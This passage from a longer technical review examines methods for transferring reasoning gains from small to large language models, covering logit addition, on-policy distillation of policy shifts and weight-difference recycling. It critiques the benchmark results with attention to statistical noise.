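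The other pair is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning. Here the target is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which already reasons at length. Both models in the pair went through the supervised stage, so the subtraction leaves only the effect of reinforcement learning.

| Trained source | Test | Source pair | Target | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
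| One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 6.7 → 13.3 | 14.6 → 17.5 | 44% |
| One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 4.6 → 7.1 | 8.3 → 11.2 | 116% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 16.2 → 30.0 | 45.8 → 47.5 | 12% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 18.8 → 23.8 | 35.0 → 37.9 | 58% |

The targets gain 2.9 points in three rows and 1.7 in the fourth. All four combinations beat their trained source. The recovery rate can't be calculated because neither target was trained directly with the same reinforcement learning in the study.

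The ratios for the one-problem pair are sensitive to the starting scores. The starting scores of 6.7% and 4.6% come from Wang and colleagues, who limited answers to 3,072 tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 11.3% and 5.7% for the same untrained model, which would make the ratios 145% and 207%.

The DeepScaleR ratios are more reliable because all the scores come from one evaluation. Over the two tests, the small model gained 18.8 points in total and the large one 4.6, a ratio of 24%. The small model's improvement is real, since DeepScaleR was the only one of the many reinforcement-learned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B tested by Hochlehnert and colleagues that improved robustly across benchmarks. With the longer token limit, its gains on the two tests were 8.3 and 8.0 points instead of 13.8 and 5.0. Some of the 13.8 points on AIME 2024 may therefore come from finishing within 8,192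 tokens, which was also the limit in DeepScaleR's first stage of training. Learning to finish within the limit helps a model less if it already does so.

Format may also contribute to the gains. Wang and colleagues found that correcting how the model presents its answers may account for much of the improvement from some training problems and from full training sets. A bonus for varied output added 27.4 points on MATH500, even with no reward for right answers. A large base model's starting score also depends on factors like format. Qwen2.5-32B scored 14.6% on AIME 2024 here without any transfer, more than the 12.5% it reached in RAST with a difference taken from 1.5B models.

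### What 30 problems can resolve

Eight answers to each of 30 problems make 240 answers, so a gain of 2.9 points is seven more correct answers and a gain of 1.7 is four. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on a test this small. In their results, the standard deviation of a single run on AIME is typically around 5 points. Averaging eight runs reduces this to about 1.8, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 2.5. The largest gain in the reinforcement-learning test is only slightly larger than this last standard deviation.

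Scores from repeated tests of a single model vary by similar amounts. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.9%, 43.8% and 47.5% on AIME 2024 with three random seeds, where each score was an average over eight answers. Its scores on AIME 2025 spanned 2.5 points.

All four comparisons are positive. Together they add up to 25 more correct answers out of 960, an average gain of 2.6 points with a standard deviation of roughly 1.3, so a small benefit on these 60 problems is likely. But the transfer ratio in any one row could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the data can't show whether the one-problem difference transfers better than DeepScaleR's.

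### Training the small model to suit the large one

A source model learns from its own kind of text, but during transfer it scores text shaped largely by the target. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch with a variant called ThinkLogit-DPO, which gives the small model extra preference training before the subtraction. For each problem from the harder levels of the MATH training set, they sampled five answers from each model, then paired right answers from one model with wrong answers from the other.

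Where the target was right and the source wrong, the training favours the target's short answer over the source's long one. This should stop the small model from pushing the target away from solutions it would have found by itself. Where the source was right and the target wrong, the training favours the long answer, which should strengthen the push where the target needs it. For each pair, direct preference optimization raises

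log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

where r is β times the policy shift since the start of this extra training, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. About 78% of the 55,183 available pairs favoured the source. Training used a random 10,000 of them and changed 78 million parameters.

The target model's average score on the six benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 43.5%. Its average on the four mathematics tests rose by 1.7 points, although its AIME 2024 score fell slightly, and its programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in programming to the training pairs, which were all mathematical, and suggest that other subjects would need their own pairs. This is plausible but untested, and the science score rose by 0.6 points even though the pairs included no science questions either.

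To test whether both kinds of pair matter, they trained versions on only one kind and tested them on AMC. Training only on pairs that favour the source gave 57.2%, and training only on pairs that favour the target gave 51.9%, compared with 63.7% for the mixture. Pairing the source's own right and wrong answers gave 58.8%. Supervised training on correct answers also scored below the mixture, with 44.7% using the target's answers, 55.6% using the source's and 60.9% using DeepSeek-R1's.

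Zhang and colleagues leave the ordinary transfer out of this argument's comparison, though it scored 62.2% on AMC with no extra training. Every alternative did worse than giving the small model no extra training, and the full mixture did better by five answers out of 320. The experiment is stronger evidence that careless extra training damages the difference than that the right training improves it. The variant also ties the source to one target, and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed set of pairs can't adapt to errors that appear later.

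### Targets with another vocabulary

Adding logits requires a score for the same token in all three models. To use the Qwen source pair with other families, Zhang and colleagues matched the vocabularies by minimum edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. A token in both vocabularies, such as "Wait", matches itself. A token in only one is matched to the closest string in the other, which may have a different meaning. The matching happens once, before any text is generated, so it doesn't slow the models down. The byte-level conversion described earlier avoids these approximate matches.

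The targets were Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Ai2's OLMo-2-32B-Instruct and LG's EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct. All three improved on MATH500, and EXAONE gained the most, at 25.9 points. Gains this large on 500 problems are unlikely to be due to chance, and they show that a logit difference can help even when the source and target don't share a base model.

This experiment provides limited evidence about reinforcement learning, for two reasons. The source was again the distilled model, so the experiment transferred the effect of supervised training. That model is also strong on this benchmark by itself, scoring 84.9% with a 32,768-token limit in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. A target could therefore improve considerably by following the source and still be no better than it.

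### Longer answers without a trained source

Zhang and colleagues compared transfer with budget forcing, a simpler way to get long answers. It replaces the token that would end the answer with a word such as "Wait", so that the model has to continue. The answers became longer, but beyond a point the extra length stopped raising accuracy, and the model often restated the same conclusion in a loop. They used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B for this test because the base model produced poor text when forced to continue, so the comparison with transfer isn't exact.

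They also put one long worked solution in the target's prompt. The target then wrote longer answers but got fewer of them right. Several examples might work better than one, but both results make it unlikely that length alone produces the gain from transfer.

With transfer, the target model also used many more words associated with checking, backtracking and trying alternatives. But the word list includes "but", "also", "back" and "again", which are common in text without any of these behaviors, so the counts add little evidence beyond the accuracy scores.

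### The argument for linearity, and how long answers fail

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that adding logits follows from theory, without assuming linearity. They use the standard derivation from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, with the source's policy shift standing in for the reward. The derivation explains why the combination rule is linear in the logits, but it doesn't imply that accuracy changes in proportion to λ, or that a reward learned by one model suits another. On AMC, accuracy peaked at λ = 1 in a sweep from 0.5 to 1.5.

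The argument also assumes a kind of training that the main source model never had, since it learned from written solutions. The one-problem pair comes closer. Wang and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001, but they added a bonus, also with weight 0.001, for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. If both terms applied to whole answers, the optimum would be proportional to √π₀ × exp(r/0.002), and the policy shift would be

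log π\*(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) = r(x, y)/0.002 − ½ log π₀(y | x) + constant

The middle term is largest for answers to which the untrained source model gave a low probability. Adding this shift to a target model would make those answers more likely whether or not they are correct, so the difference would contain more than the reward.

Zhang and colleagues also describe how the combined model goes wrong over long answers. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The model correctly worked out that a pile of 21 is a win for the player to move, but then listed 21 as a losing position. This error hid a pattern that repeats every five counters, and the model went back to working through the piles one by one until it reached its length limit. On a geometry problem, it repeatedly derived the same condition for more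 than a thousand tokens and then guessed the answer.

They blame the constant push towards longer reasoning for some of this looping and suggest reducing λ when the text begins to repeat. The untrained source may also contribute. Wang and colleagues give its context length as 4,096 tokens, half the limit on answers here. After that point, the subtraction uses scores from a model running beyond the context length it was built for.

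### Vision-language models

*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo et al., 2026) applied the same method to vision-language models, which read images as well as text. It first appeared in 2025 and was published at ICLR in 2026. Each source pair uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct as the model without the further training, and the targets are the 32B and 72B versions. All three models had already been post-trained, so the subtraction isolates the effect of the training that came afterwards. Other researchers have transferred reasoning to vision-language models by adding weights.

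Two of the trained sources, ThinkLite-VL-7B and VL-Rethinker-7B, were trained with reinforcement learning. The third, OpenVLThinker-7B, was trained by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training, so its difference reflects both. The tests cover mathematics with diagrams (MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision), questions from many academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) and a mixed set (R1-Onevision-Bench). All models used greedy decoding, and λ was 0.5. The table gives the results for VL-Rethinker, the only source with directly trained versions of both targets to compare against.

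| Model | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU-Pro | R1-Onevision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained source | 68.2 | 46.3 | 25.1 | 36.9 | 32.1 | 41.7 |
| 7B, trained source | 74.9 | 54.2 | 32.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 50.1 |
| 32B target | 74.7 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
| 32B with transfer | 78.1 | 55.3 | 39.2 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 55.6 |
| 32B trained directly | 78.8 | 56.9 | 40.5 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 55.5 |
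| 72B target | 74.8 | 55.1 | 38.1 | 51.6 | 50.4 | 54.0 |
| 72B with transfer | 78.1 | 58.6 | 39.5 | 53.1 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| 72B trained directly | 80.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 59.9 |

At 32B, the average with transfer is as high as with direct training, a recovery rate of 103%. The rate is this high because transfer gained more than direct training on MMMU-Pro and R1-Onevision-Bench, where direct training added only 1.1 and 1.4 points. On the three mathematics tests, transfer recovers 61% of the gain from direct training. The 72B target is a better test because direct training improved it by almost 6 points, of which transfer recovers 46%.

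The transfer ratio is lower, at 29% for the 32B target and 33% for the 72B. These figures are close to the 24% for DeepScaleR and were measured on thousands of problems instead of 60. The trained 7B model has a lower average score than either untrained target, so the targets did more than reproduce its answers.

A larger gain in the source pair doesn't reliably mean a larger gain in the target. OpenVLThinker improved its 7B model by 1.4 points on average, and its difference added 2.2 points to the 32B target. ThinkLite improved the 7B model by 6.0 points, but its difference added only 1.6. Part of these small gains in the target could come from the prompts, because each trained source has its own template and changing the prompt can shift a target's score without changing its reasoning.

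Xiao and colleagues also varied λ when adding the VL-Rethinker difference to the 32B target. The best values gave 57.2% on MathVerse and 40.3% on MathVision, about the same as direct training, but they chose those values using the test scores. Contrastive decoding, an older method that favours tokens on which a stronger model is more confident than a weaker one, peaked at about 55% on MathVerse, nearly as high as the transfer at its default strength. Some of the benefit may therefore come from comparing two models' token scores, even without new knowledge from reinforcement learning.

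The vision results differ from ThinkLogit's when models get several attempts per problem. On 114 MathVision problems, the 32B model with transfer beat the untrained target on the first attempt, but the untrained target overtook it as attempts increased. In ThinkLogit, the preference-trained variant's lead over its target on AIME 2025 grew from 13 points with one attempt to about 17 with sixteen. The type of training may explain this difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, while a model with supervised training on long solutions increased its lead from 5.7 to 13.5.

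Some vision transfers failed. Adding OpenVLThinker's difference to the 72B model lowered its MathVision score by 1.9 points and left its R1-Onevision-Bench score unchanged. On the original MMMU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, Xiao and colleagues found no statistically significant gain in some cases, either from transfer or from direct training. In one example, the 7B source misjudged which religious groups matched a photograph, and the combined model made the same mistake, although the untrained 32B model had answered correctly. Automatic rewards for final answers do little to teach a small model facts it lacks, and its logit difference can pass the resulting errors to the larger model.

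Running three models added less time here than in the text experiments. On eight A100 GPUs, the 32B target and its two 7B models finished a MathVision subset in 501 seconds, 11% longer than the 451 seconds the directly trained 32B model took. A version built on the standard Hugging Face library took 19,133 seconds. Most of the speedup comes from vLLM, a faster engine that also speeds up single models. The GPUs still have to hold all three models in memory.

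## Training a larger model on a small model's policy shift

Adding logits during generation requires running three models for every answer. In 2026, several research groups avoided this by using the difference between the two source models to train the target, so that only the target has to run afterward.

Their methods are forms of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. The student usually learns to match the teacher's probabilities, but in the new methods it learns from the teacher's policy shift, which is the change in each token's log-probability over the teacher's own training.

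### How Direct-OPD works

Feng and colleagues call their method Direct-OPD. The target writes answers of up to 2,048 tokens to mathematics questions. At each position, both source models score the target's 16 most likely tokens given the same preceding text, and these scores give each token's policy shift. The update makes tokens with a high shift more likely and tokens with a low shift less likely, while a KL penalty keeps the target close to its starting point. The method doesn't check whether answers are correct, so the target can learn even from unfinished ones.

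For whole answers, the training maximises

average of S(x, y) − γ × KL(π ‖ π_start)

where S(x, y) is the policy shift of answer y to question x, π is the target during training, π_start is the target before it, and γ is the weight of the penalty. This is the objective from the derivation of logit addition, with the policy shift as the reward, so the optimum has the same form:

log π\*(y | x) = log π_start(y | x) + S(x, y)/γ + constant

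This is the logit sum with λ = 1/γ. In the earlier three-token example, the target gave "Wait" a probability of 14%. Training with γ = 1 would move that probability towards 64%, and γ = 2 would move it towards 35%.

Feng and colleagues also keep the token-by-token approximation of the decoding methods, crediting each token with its own shift and ignoring its effect on later tokens. The link between shift and reward is no firmer than in those methods. The formula that equates the shift with reward divides by β, which was zero in their own reinforcement learning runs. The derivation gives a reason to try the objective, but only experiments can show whether following the shift improves accuracy.

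Besides changing the compute needed to run the target, training makes it reproduce the sum with its own weights, so it can apply behavior learned in one place elsewhere. Feng and colleagues tested this on 64 fixed texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. After training on 2,048-token answers, the target's likely tokens had moved in the direction of the source's shift well beyond the first 2,048 positions.

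### Gains from 1.5B source pairs

The main source pair is R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning. As with DeepScaleR, the subtraction removes the effect of DeepSeek's supervised stage. A second pair, Nemotron-1.5B and QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, comes from a different training pipeline. The scores are averages over 32 answers per problem, with a limit of 31,744 tokens.

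| Model | AIME 2024 | Transfer ratio | AIME 2025 | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JustRL source pair** | 28.5 → 51.3 | | 24.0 → 37.5 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 44% | 36.8 → 43.2 | 47% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 28% | 40.5 → 48.8 | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 22% | 65.6 → 68.8 | 24% |
| **QuestA source pair** | 61.8 → 72.5 | | 49.5 → 62.3 | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 59.0 | 100% | 36.8 → 43.1 | 49% |
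| R1-Distill-7B | 56.3 → 61.2 | 46% | 39.5 → 44.0 | 35% |

These gains are much more reliable than those in the ThinkLogit test of reinforcement learning because they come from averages over 32 answers per problem. By the same estimate of noise, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, and the smallest gain in the table is 3.2 points.

All three targets score higher than JustRL-1.5B after the transfer, and two of them already did before it. The first half of the table is therefore good evidence that a model can learn from the training of a weaker one. The ratios for Qwen3-4B are low partly because it had little room to improve. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning removed 32% of the small model's errors, and the transfer removed 15 to 19% of each target's errors.

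The second half has a better transfer ratio but a less useful result. Qwen3-1.7B gained as many points on AIME 2024 as Nemotron-1.5B had gained from QuestA training, but it finished at 59.0%, below Nemotron-1.5B's score even before that training. Using the QuestA model directly would therefore work better for anyone who has it.

### Imitation and transfer

When Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B to match JustRL-1.5B outright, its AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the small model's own 51.3%. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, which develops a nearly identical method, explain such failures by splitting the training signal of ordinary distillation in two:

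trained source − target's start = (trained source − untrained source) + (untrained source − target's start)

Each term is a log-probability of the same token. The first bracket is the policy shift, and the second is the difference between the two models before reinforcement learning. Because of the second bracket, ordinary distillation would make the target imitate the small model even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing and the first bracket were zero.

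Fu and colleagues tested both signals with a Qwen3-1.7B source and a Qwen3-8B target. The target scored 41.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation and 50.8% after training on the policy shift with γ at 1.5. But ordinary distillation corresponds to a γ of 1, and it reached 46.2% when they raised its penalty to the same 1.5. The corresponding scores on AIME 2025 were 34.4%, 42.1% and 39.4%. More than half of the policy shift's apparent advantage therefore came from the stronger penalty, which holds the target closer to its starting policy and also helps ordinary distillation.

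Imitation also worked better in one comparison, a test of following instructions. The 8B target scored 47.7% after imitating the trained 1.7B model and 45.1% after learning from that model's policy shift.

### Compared with direct reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues compared two ways to improve R1-Distill-7B: training it directly with reinforcement learning, or training R1-Distill-1.5B for the same number of steps and transferring the resulting policy shift to the 7B model. They tested transfers from the small model's checkpoints at 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 steps. On AIME 2025, the transfers from step 600 onwards scored higher than direct training at a comparable elapsed time. The shift from step 300 was weaker.

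The small model's full run took half as long as the large model's on the same GPUs. The transfer added four hours on eight GPUs, so the indirect route used about half the GPU time of the direct run. The comparison doesn't show which route would score higher if the direct run continued until it stopped improving.

Fu and colleagues report the scores needed to calculate a recovery rate. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics for 500 steps of GRPO and transferred each model's policy shift to Qwen3-8B, which they also trained directly for 400 steps. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024 and 2025 and two rounds of HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. Qwen3-8B scored 17.3% at the start and 44.5% after direct training.

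| Source | Trained source alone | Target imitating it | Target with its shift | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.5 | 28.3 | 36.6 | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.5 | 43.6 | 47.5 | 111% |

The 111% reflects the direct run more than the transfer. The trained 4B model alone beats the directly trained 8B model, so the 8B model had probably not finished learning. The transfer beats its source by one point. The 1.7B row is more impressive, because the target finishes 11 points above the source.

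The choice of target also matters. Qwen3 models can run in a thinking mode, which writes long reasoning before the answer, or in a non-thinking mode. Fu and colleagues' 8B model evidently ran in non-thinking mode, since it started at 24.4% on AIME 2024, while the smaller Qwen3-4B in Feng and colleagues' main experiment started at 72.5%. In a separate test by Feng and colleagues, the non-thinking Qwen3-4B reached 63.5% on AIME 2025 with reinforcement learning, and the same level with a shift from the 1.7B model. The Qwen3-4B from their main experiment had scored 65.6% on that test before any of this training. A large part of what reinforcement learning adds in non-thinking mode may therefore be long reasoning that the target can already do in thinking mode. If so, the shift only has to elicit that reasoning, which would explain why transfer ratios near 100% are common for non-thinking targets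 and rare for other targets.

Fu and colleagues also compared the policy shifts of the 1.7B and 8B models. Using 2,048 answers that the 8B model wrote before its training, they measured how reinforcement learning had changed each token's log-probability under each model. Within an answer, the median Pearson correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.64. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the changes, was only 0.32. The changes seem to match mainly on a limited number of tokens where they are large, and much less on the rest.

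The savings depend on how long the small model trains. Once the 4B model has been trained, the transfer to the 8B model takes about 15% as long as training the 8B model directly. But Fu and colleagues project that reusing one 1,200-step run of the 4B model for four targets would cut total training time by only 15.3%. With one or two such targets, direct training would probably be faster.

### Combining several shifts

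Because the source pair is separate from the target model, a developer can apply one shift after another. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the JustRL shift for 300 steps, then on the QuestA shift for another 300, and report that the gains accumulate. The QuestA shift alone already brings this model to 59.0% on AIME 2024, which is the relevant baseline for the combined result.

Fu and colleagues trained one 8B target model on three policy shifts at once, taken from 1.7B models specialised in mathematics, code and instruction following respectively. Each batch of questions came from one subject. Compared with transferring each shift separately, this raised the mathematics average from 36.6% to 37.8% and the code average from 39.2% to 41.0%, but lowered the instruction-following score from 45.1% to 38.8%. The changes needed for mathematics and code are apparently compatible with each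 other but conflict with those needed for instruction following.

### Long answers and weak penalties

The policy shift is reliable only on text that the source models can evaluate well. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps with different limits on answer length. It scored 48.8% on the two AIME tests with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, and 45.6% with a limit of 6,000. Training with the longer limit moved the model further in the direction of the shift but resulted in lower accuracy. They suspect that the small models are unreliable late in a long text written by another model, where their predictions may differ greatly from each other for no good reason.

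A weak penalty causes similar trouble. When γ is too low, the target drifts into text to which both source models assign very low probability, and the difference between those probabilities is mostly noise. When γ is too high, the target can't follow the shift at all. The best fixed value varied between pairs of source and target. A higher average shift on the target's text didn't reliably mean better accuracy, so a developer can't treat the shift as a score to maximise.

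Feng and colleagues adjust γ automatically between 0.5 and 2.5. They raise it by 1% when the average shift on the target's likely tokens is positive and lower it by 1% when the shift is negative. Fu and colleagues instead tried a range of fixed values, and accuracy peaked near 1.1 for the 4B source and 1.6 for the 1.7B source. These values correspond to a λ of about 0.9 and 0.6 when adding logits, so the best weight was lower for the smaller source's shift.

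### Which differences transfer

Direct-OPD uses only source pairs from reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of difference on the same target, Qwen3-8B, keeping γ at 1. They averaged accuracy over eight mathematics competitions, on which the target started at 18.4%.

| Difference | Origin | Source pair | Target's gain | Transfer ratio |
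|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained − untrained | reinforcement learning | 8.9 → 25.2 | +9.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained − untrained | reinforcement learning | 17.8 → 44.7 | +26.8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned − untuned | supervised | 17.8 → 36.0 | +18.2 | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B − Qwen2.5-Math-7B | supervised | 0.8 → 33.7 | +24.6 | 75% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B − Qwen2.5-7B | mixed | 1.8 → 43.9 | +32.2 | 76% |
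| Qwen3-4B − Qwen3-1.7B | size | 8.9 → 17.8 | +3.4 | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B − Qwen3-1.7B | size | 8.9 → 19.5 | +3.1 | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B − Qwen3-4B | size | 17.8 → 19.5 | 0.0 | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B − Qwen2.5-7B | model generation | 1.8 → 18.4 | +8.2 | 49% |

Wu and colleagues list the Skywork difference under reinforcement learning, but Fu and colleagues describe the Skywork model as the product of several training methods. The study's largest gain, which came from this difference, therefore can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Differences from supervised training also transfer, so this kind of transfer doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

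Wu and colleagues conclude that differences between models transfer when they come from training, but weakly or not at all when they come from size alone. Their cleanest evidence comes from subtracting the same 1.7B model from Qwen3-4B before and after Qwen3-4B's reinforcement learning. The difference taken before reinforcement learning added 3.4 points to the target model's score, and the one taken after added 25.9.

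The contrast is weaker than the raw gains suggest, because differences in size do transfer, though at a lower rate than differences from training. Qwen3-4B scores less than two points below both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so there was little to transfer from those two pairs. Where the gap within the pair was larger, between 30 and 49% of it transferred. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) got a similar result by subtracting Qwen3-0.6B from Qwen3-4B. Those two models differed by 13.2 points in mathematics, and the 8B target gained 6.0 points, or 45% of the difference. Both source models were weaker than the target, and neither had any extra training.

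The 100% ratio for Qwen3-4B is also hard to interpret, because the source and target started within a point of each other. The target would show the same ratio whether it gained as much as the source or only reached the trained source's level. It finished at 45.3%, and the trained source at 44.7%. These outcomes differ for the 1.7B pair, where adding the source's full gain would have brought the target to 34.7% and matching the trained source would have brought it to 25.2%. The target reached 28.2%, closer to the trained source's level, probably in part because γ was low. On the four competitions that both studies used, the target in this pair scored 28.6% in Wu and colleagues' study and 36.6% in Fu and colleagues', where γ was 1.5.

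### Subtracting a different model

In the distillation methods, the subtracted model doesn't have to be the one the trained model started from. Wu and colleagues kept the same trained Qwen3-4B and changed only the subtracted model, which they call the reference.

| Reference | Target's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after 100 steps of training | 28.1 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, the target itself | 42.3 | +23.9 |
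| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3 | +25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 45.3 | +26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.5 | +29.1 |

When the reference is the target itself and γ is 1, the target's starting probabilities cancel out of the objective, leaving ordinary distillation. Distillation reached 42.3%, achieving 89% of the gain that the 4B model's policy shift produced. Yu and colleagues found a larger advantage for the policy shift with a similar source and target, 51.8% against 46.5% for distillation on four competitions.

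The last row is hard to reconcile with the idea that subtraction works by isolating what reinforcement learning changed. Qwen2.5-3B gave the best result as the reference, even though it belongs to an older generation and its difference from the trained model includes everything that separates the two generations. For this target, subtracting a reference that shared less with the trained model removed less of what was useful.

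The source model's accuracy gain can also be a poor predictor of how much a difference will improve the target. The 4B model gained 4.8 points between steps 100 and 500, and the difference between those checkpoints added 9.6 points to the target. It gained a similar 5.4 points between steps 500 and 1,200, but that difference added 25.0. The later training may have kept strengthening the same behaviors after they had stopped helping the small model much.

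A chain of transfers in Fu and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the 4B model's shift, then used the resulting change in the 1.7B model to train the 8B model, which reached 43.9% on the four competitions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a 1.7B model that had learned from the 4B shift scored only 26.3% on them, about the same as one trained directly with reinforcement learning. A small model can apparently pass on a shift that it can't make much use of itself.

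### Targets that fail to learn

Wu and colleagues next tested the same differences on six targets. The source and reference were both Qwen3 models. The three Qwen3 targets gained 9.8 to 27.9 points, while the three 7B targets from the older Qwen2.5 generation changed by −2.5 to +2.7 points. Transfer to Qwen2.5 also failed in code, where the 4B source raised Qwen3-8B by 2.3 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B by 6.4.

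In the failed runs, Wu and colleagues observed that the target's likely tokens never became more like those of the trained source. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose on the training questions but stayed near zero on new ones. The targets' distance from the source pair doesn't explain these failures. Measured by KL divergence, Qwen3-8B is much farther from Qwen2.5-3B than the Qwen2.5 targets are from the Qwen3 references, yet it gained 29.1 points when Qwen2.5-3B was the reference.

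Switching to a Qwen2.5-3B reference improved these targets' scores. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.8% to 8.5%, the mathematics version from 0.8% to 6.5%, and the instruction-tuned version from 6.9% to 9.1%. All three remained far below the trained 4B model's 44.7%.

The formula for the logit sum suggests why the switch helps. The sum adds the trained source's logits to the target's and subtracts the reference's. If the reference resembles the target, their logits nearly cancel, and the target learns something close to the trained source's own probabilities. The switch may therefore help by bringing the method closer to imitation, which suits a target much weaker than its source.

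Wu and colleagues attribute the outcome to compatibility between model generations. But differences taken entirely from Qwen2.5 models worked well on Qwen3-8B, so the mismatch matters in only one direction. The failed targets were also very weak, with starting scores between 0.8% and 6.9%. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-1.7B started at 8.9% and gained 16 to 19 points. Testing a strong target from an unrelated family would help separate the two causes.

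### Keeping what early and late training agree on

A policy shift compares only the start and end of the source model's training. Suppose one token gained 1 in log-probability relative to another in the first half of training and 1 more in the second, while a different token gained 3 and then lost 1. The shift is 2 in both cases, but the second change was partly reversed and may have been an accident of training.

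*Waypoint-OPD* uses a checkpoint from the middle of the source's training to distinguish these cases. At each position, it compares the early and late shifts over the target's 16 most likely tokens, after subtracting each shift's mean. It then weights the whole shift at that position by the cosine similarity between the two, keeping the shift where they fully agree, shrinking it where they partly agree, and removing it where they point in opposite directions. Finally, it rescales the weights to keep their average near 0.8.

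The source is a Qwen3-4B model trained for 1,200 steps in non-thinking mode, with the middle checkpoint at step 600. Its average score over seven mathematics competitions rose from 24.8% to 56.1%. The 30B target uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. One of the methods in the table comes from *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), which introduced a shift measured from the teacher's base model. This method updates a token only when the shift and the ordinary distillation signal have the same sign.

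| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.3 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary distillation | 51.0 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| Delta distillation | 51.5 | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| Direct-OPD | 54.0 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Shift weighted by agreement | 56.1 | 59.2 | 57.9 |

Weighting by agreement adds 1.6 to 2.2 points to Direct-OPD and scores higher in 19 of the 21 individual comparisons. The transfer ratios are between 95 and 102%. The gains are much smaller when measured against the trained 4B source. The 8B target ties with it, the 14B target leads by 3.1 points and the 30B target leads by 1.7. With unweighted Direct-OPD, only the 14B target beat the source. In code, the weighted shift raised the three targets by 7 to 12 points, while the source gained 17.7. There is no recovery rate for either subject because none of the targets had direct reinforcement learning.

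On the 8B target, removing the weights lowered the average to 53.5%, and shuffling them among positions lowered it to 51.2%, about the level of ordinary distillation. The benefit therefore depends on weakening the shift at the right positions. Moving the middle checkpoint to step 500 or 700 changed the average by less than 0.1 points.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Direct-OPD, which ran with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. That is eight times the limit Feng and colleagues recommend, because they found the shifts unreliable late in the text. Some of the advantage of weighting by agreement could come from removing bad signals that a shorter limit would also have avoided. But the long limit clearly didn't ruin the results, and Wu and colleagues used the same one.

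### Training or decoding

None of these three studies compares its trained model with a model that has the same logits added at decoding time. Feng et al. and *Waypoint-OPD* mention proxy-tuning only as related work. Wu et al. calculate the probabilities from the summed logits but do not generate answers from them.

Their calculations show how closely training reproduces the sum. For the 4B reinforcement learning pair, the KL divergence between the sum and the target was 0.107 per token before training and 0.014 after, so decoding with the sum would probably have given similar accuracy. For the difference between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, the divergence fell from 0.418 to 0.219. The small gain from that pair could mean that the sum is poor, or that 80 steps were too few for the target to learn it.

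With the Skywork difference, the target gained 32 points, but its distance from the combined model barely changed, going from 0.229 to 0.230. The target had not simply learned to copy the combined model, and decoding with the same three models could have scored much higher or much lower than it did.

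## Moving post-training weight differences between model versions

Adding a weight difference requires no extra models or further training, but the source and target must be closely related, so the method is most naturally used between versions of one model. A developer who has post-trained one release could add the weight difference to the next release instead of repeating the post-training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Llama, Tülu and OLMo models in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They call transfer from an older version to a newer one recycling, and the reverse backporting.

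### Why a weight difference might carry over

Write f(θ) for the logits that a model with weights θ gives after some text, and Δ for the weight difference. If Δ is small, then

f(θ + Δ) ≈ f(θ) + J(θ)Δ

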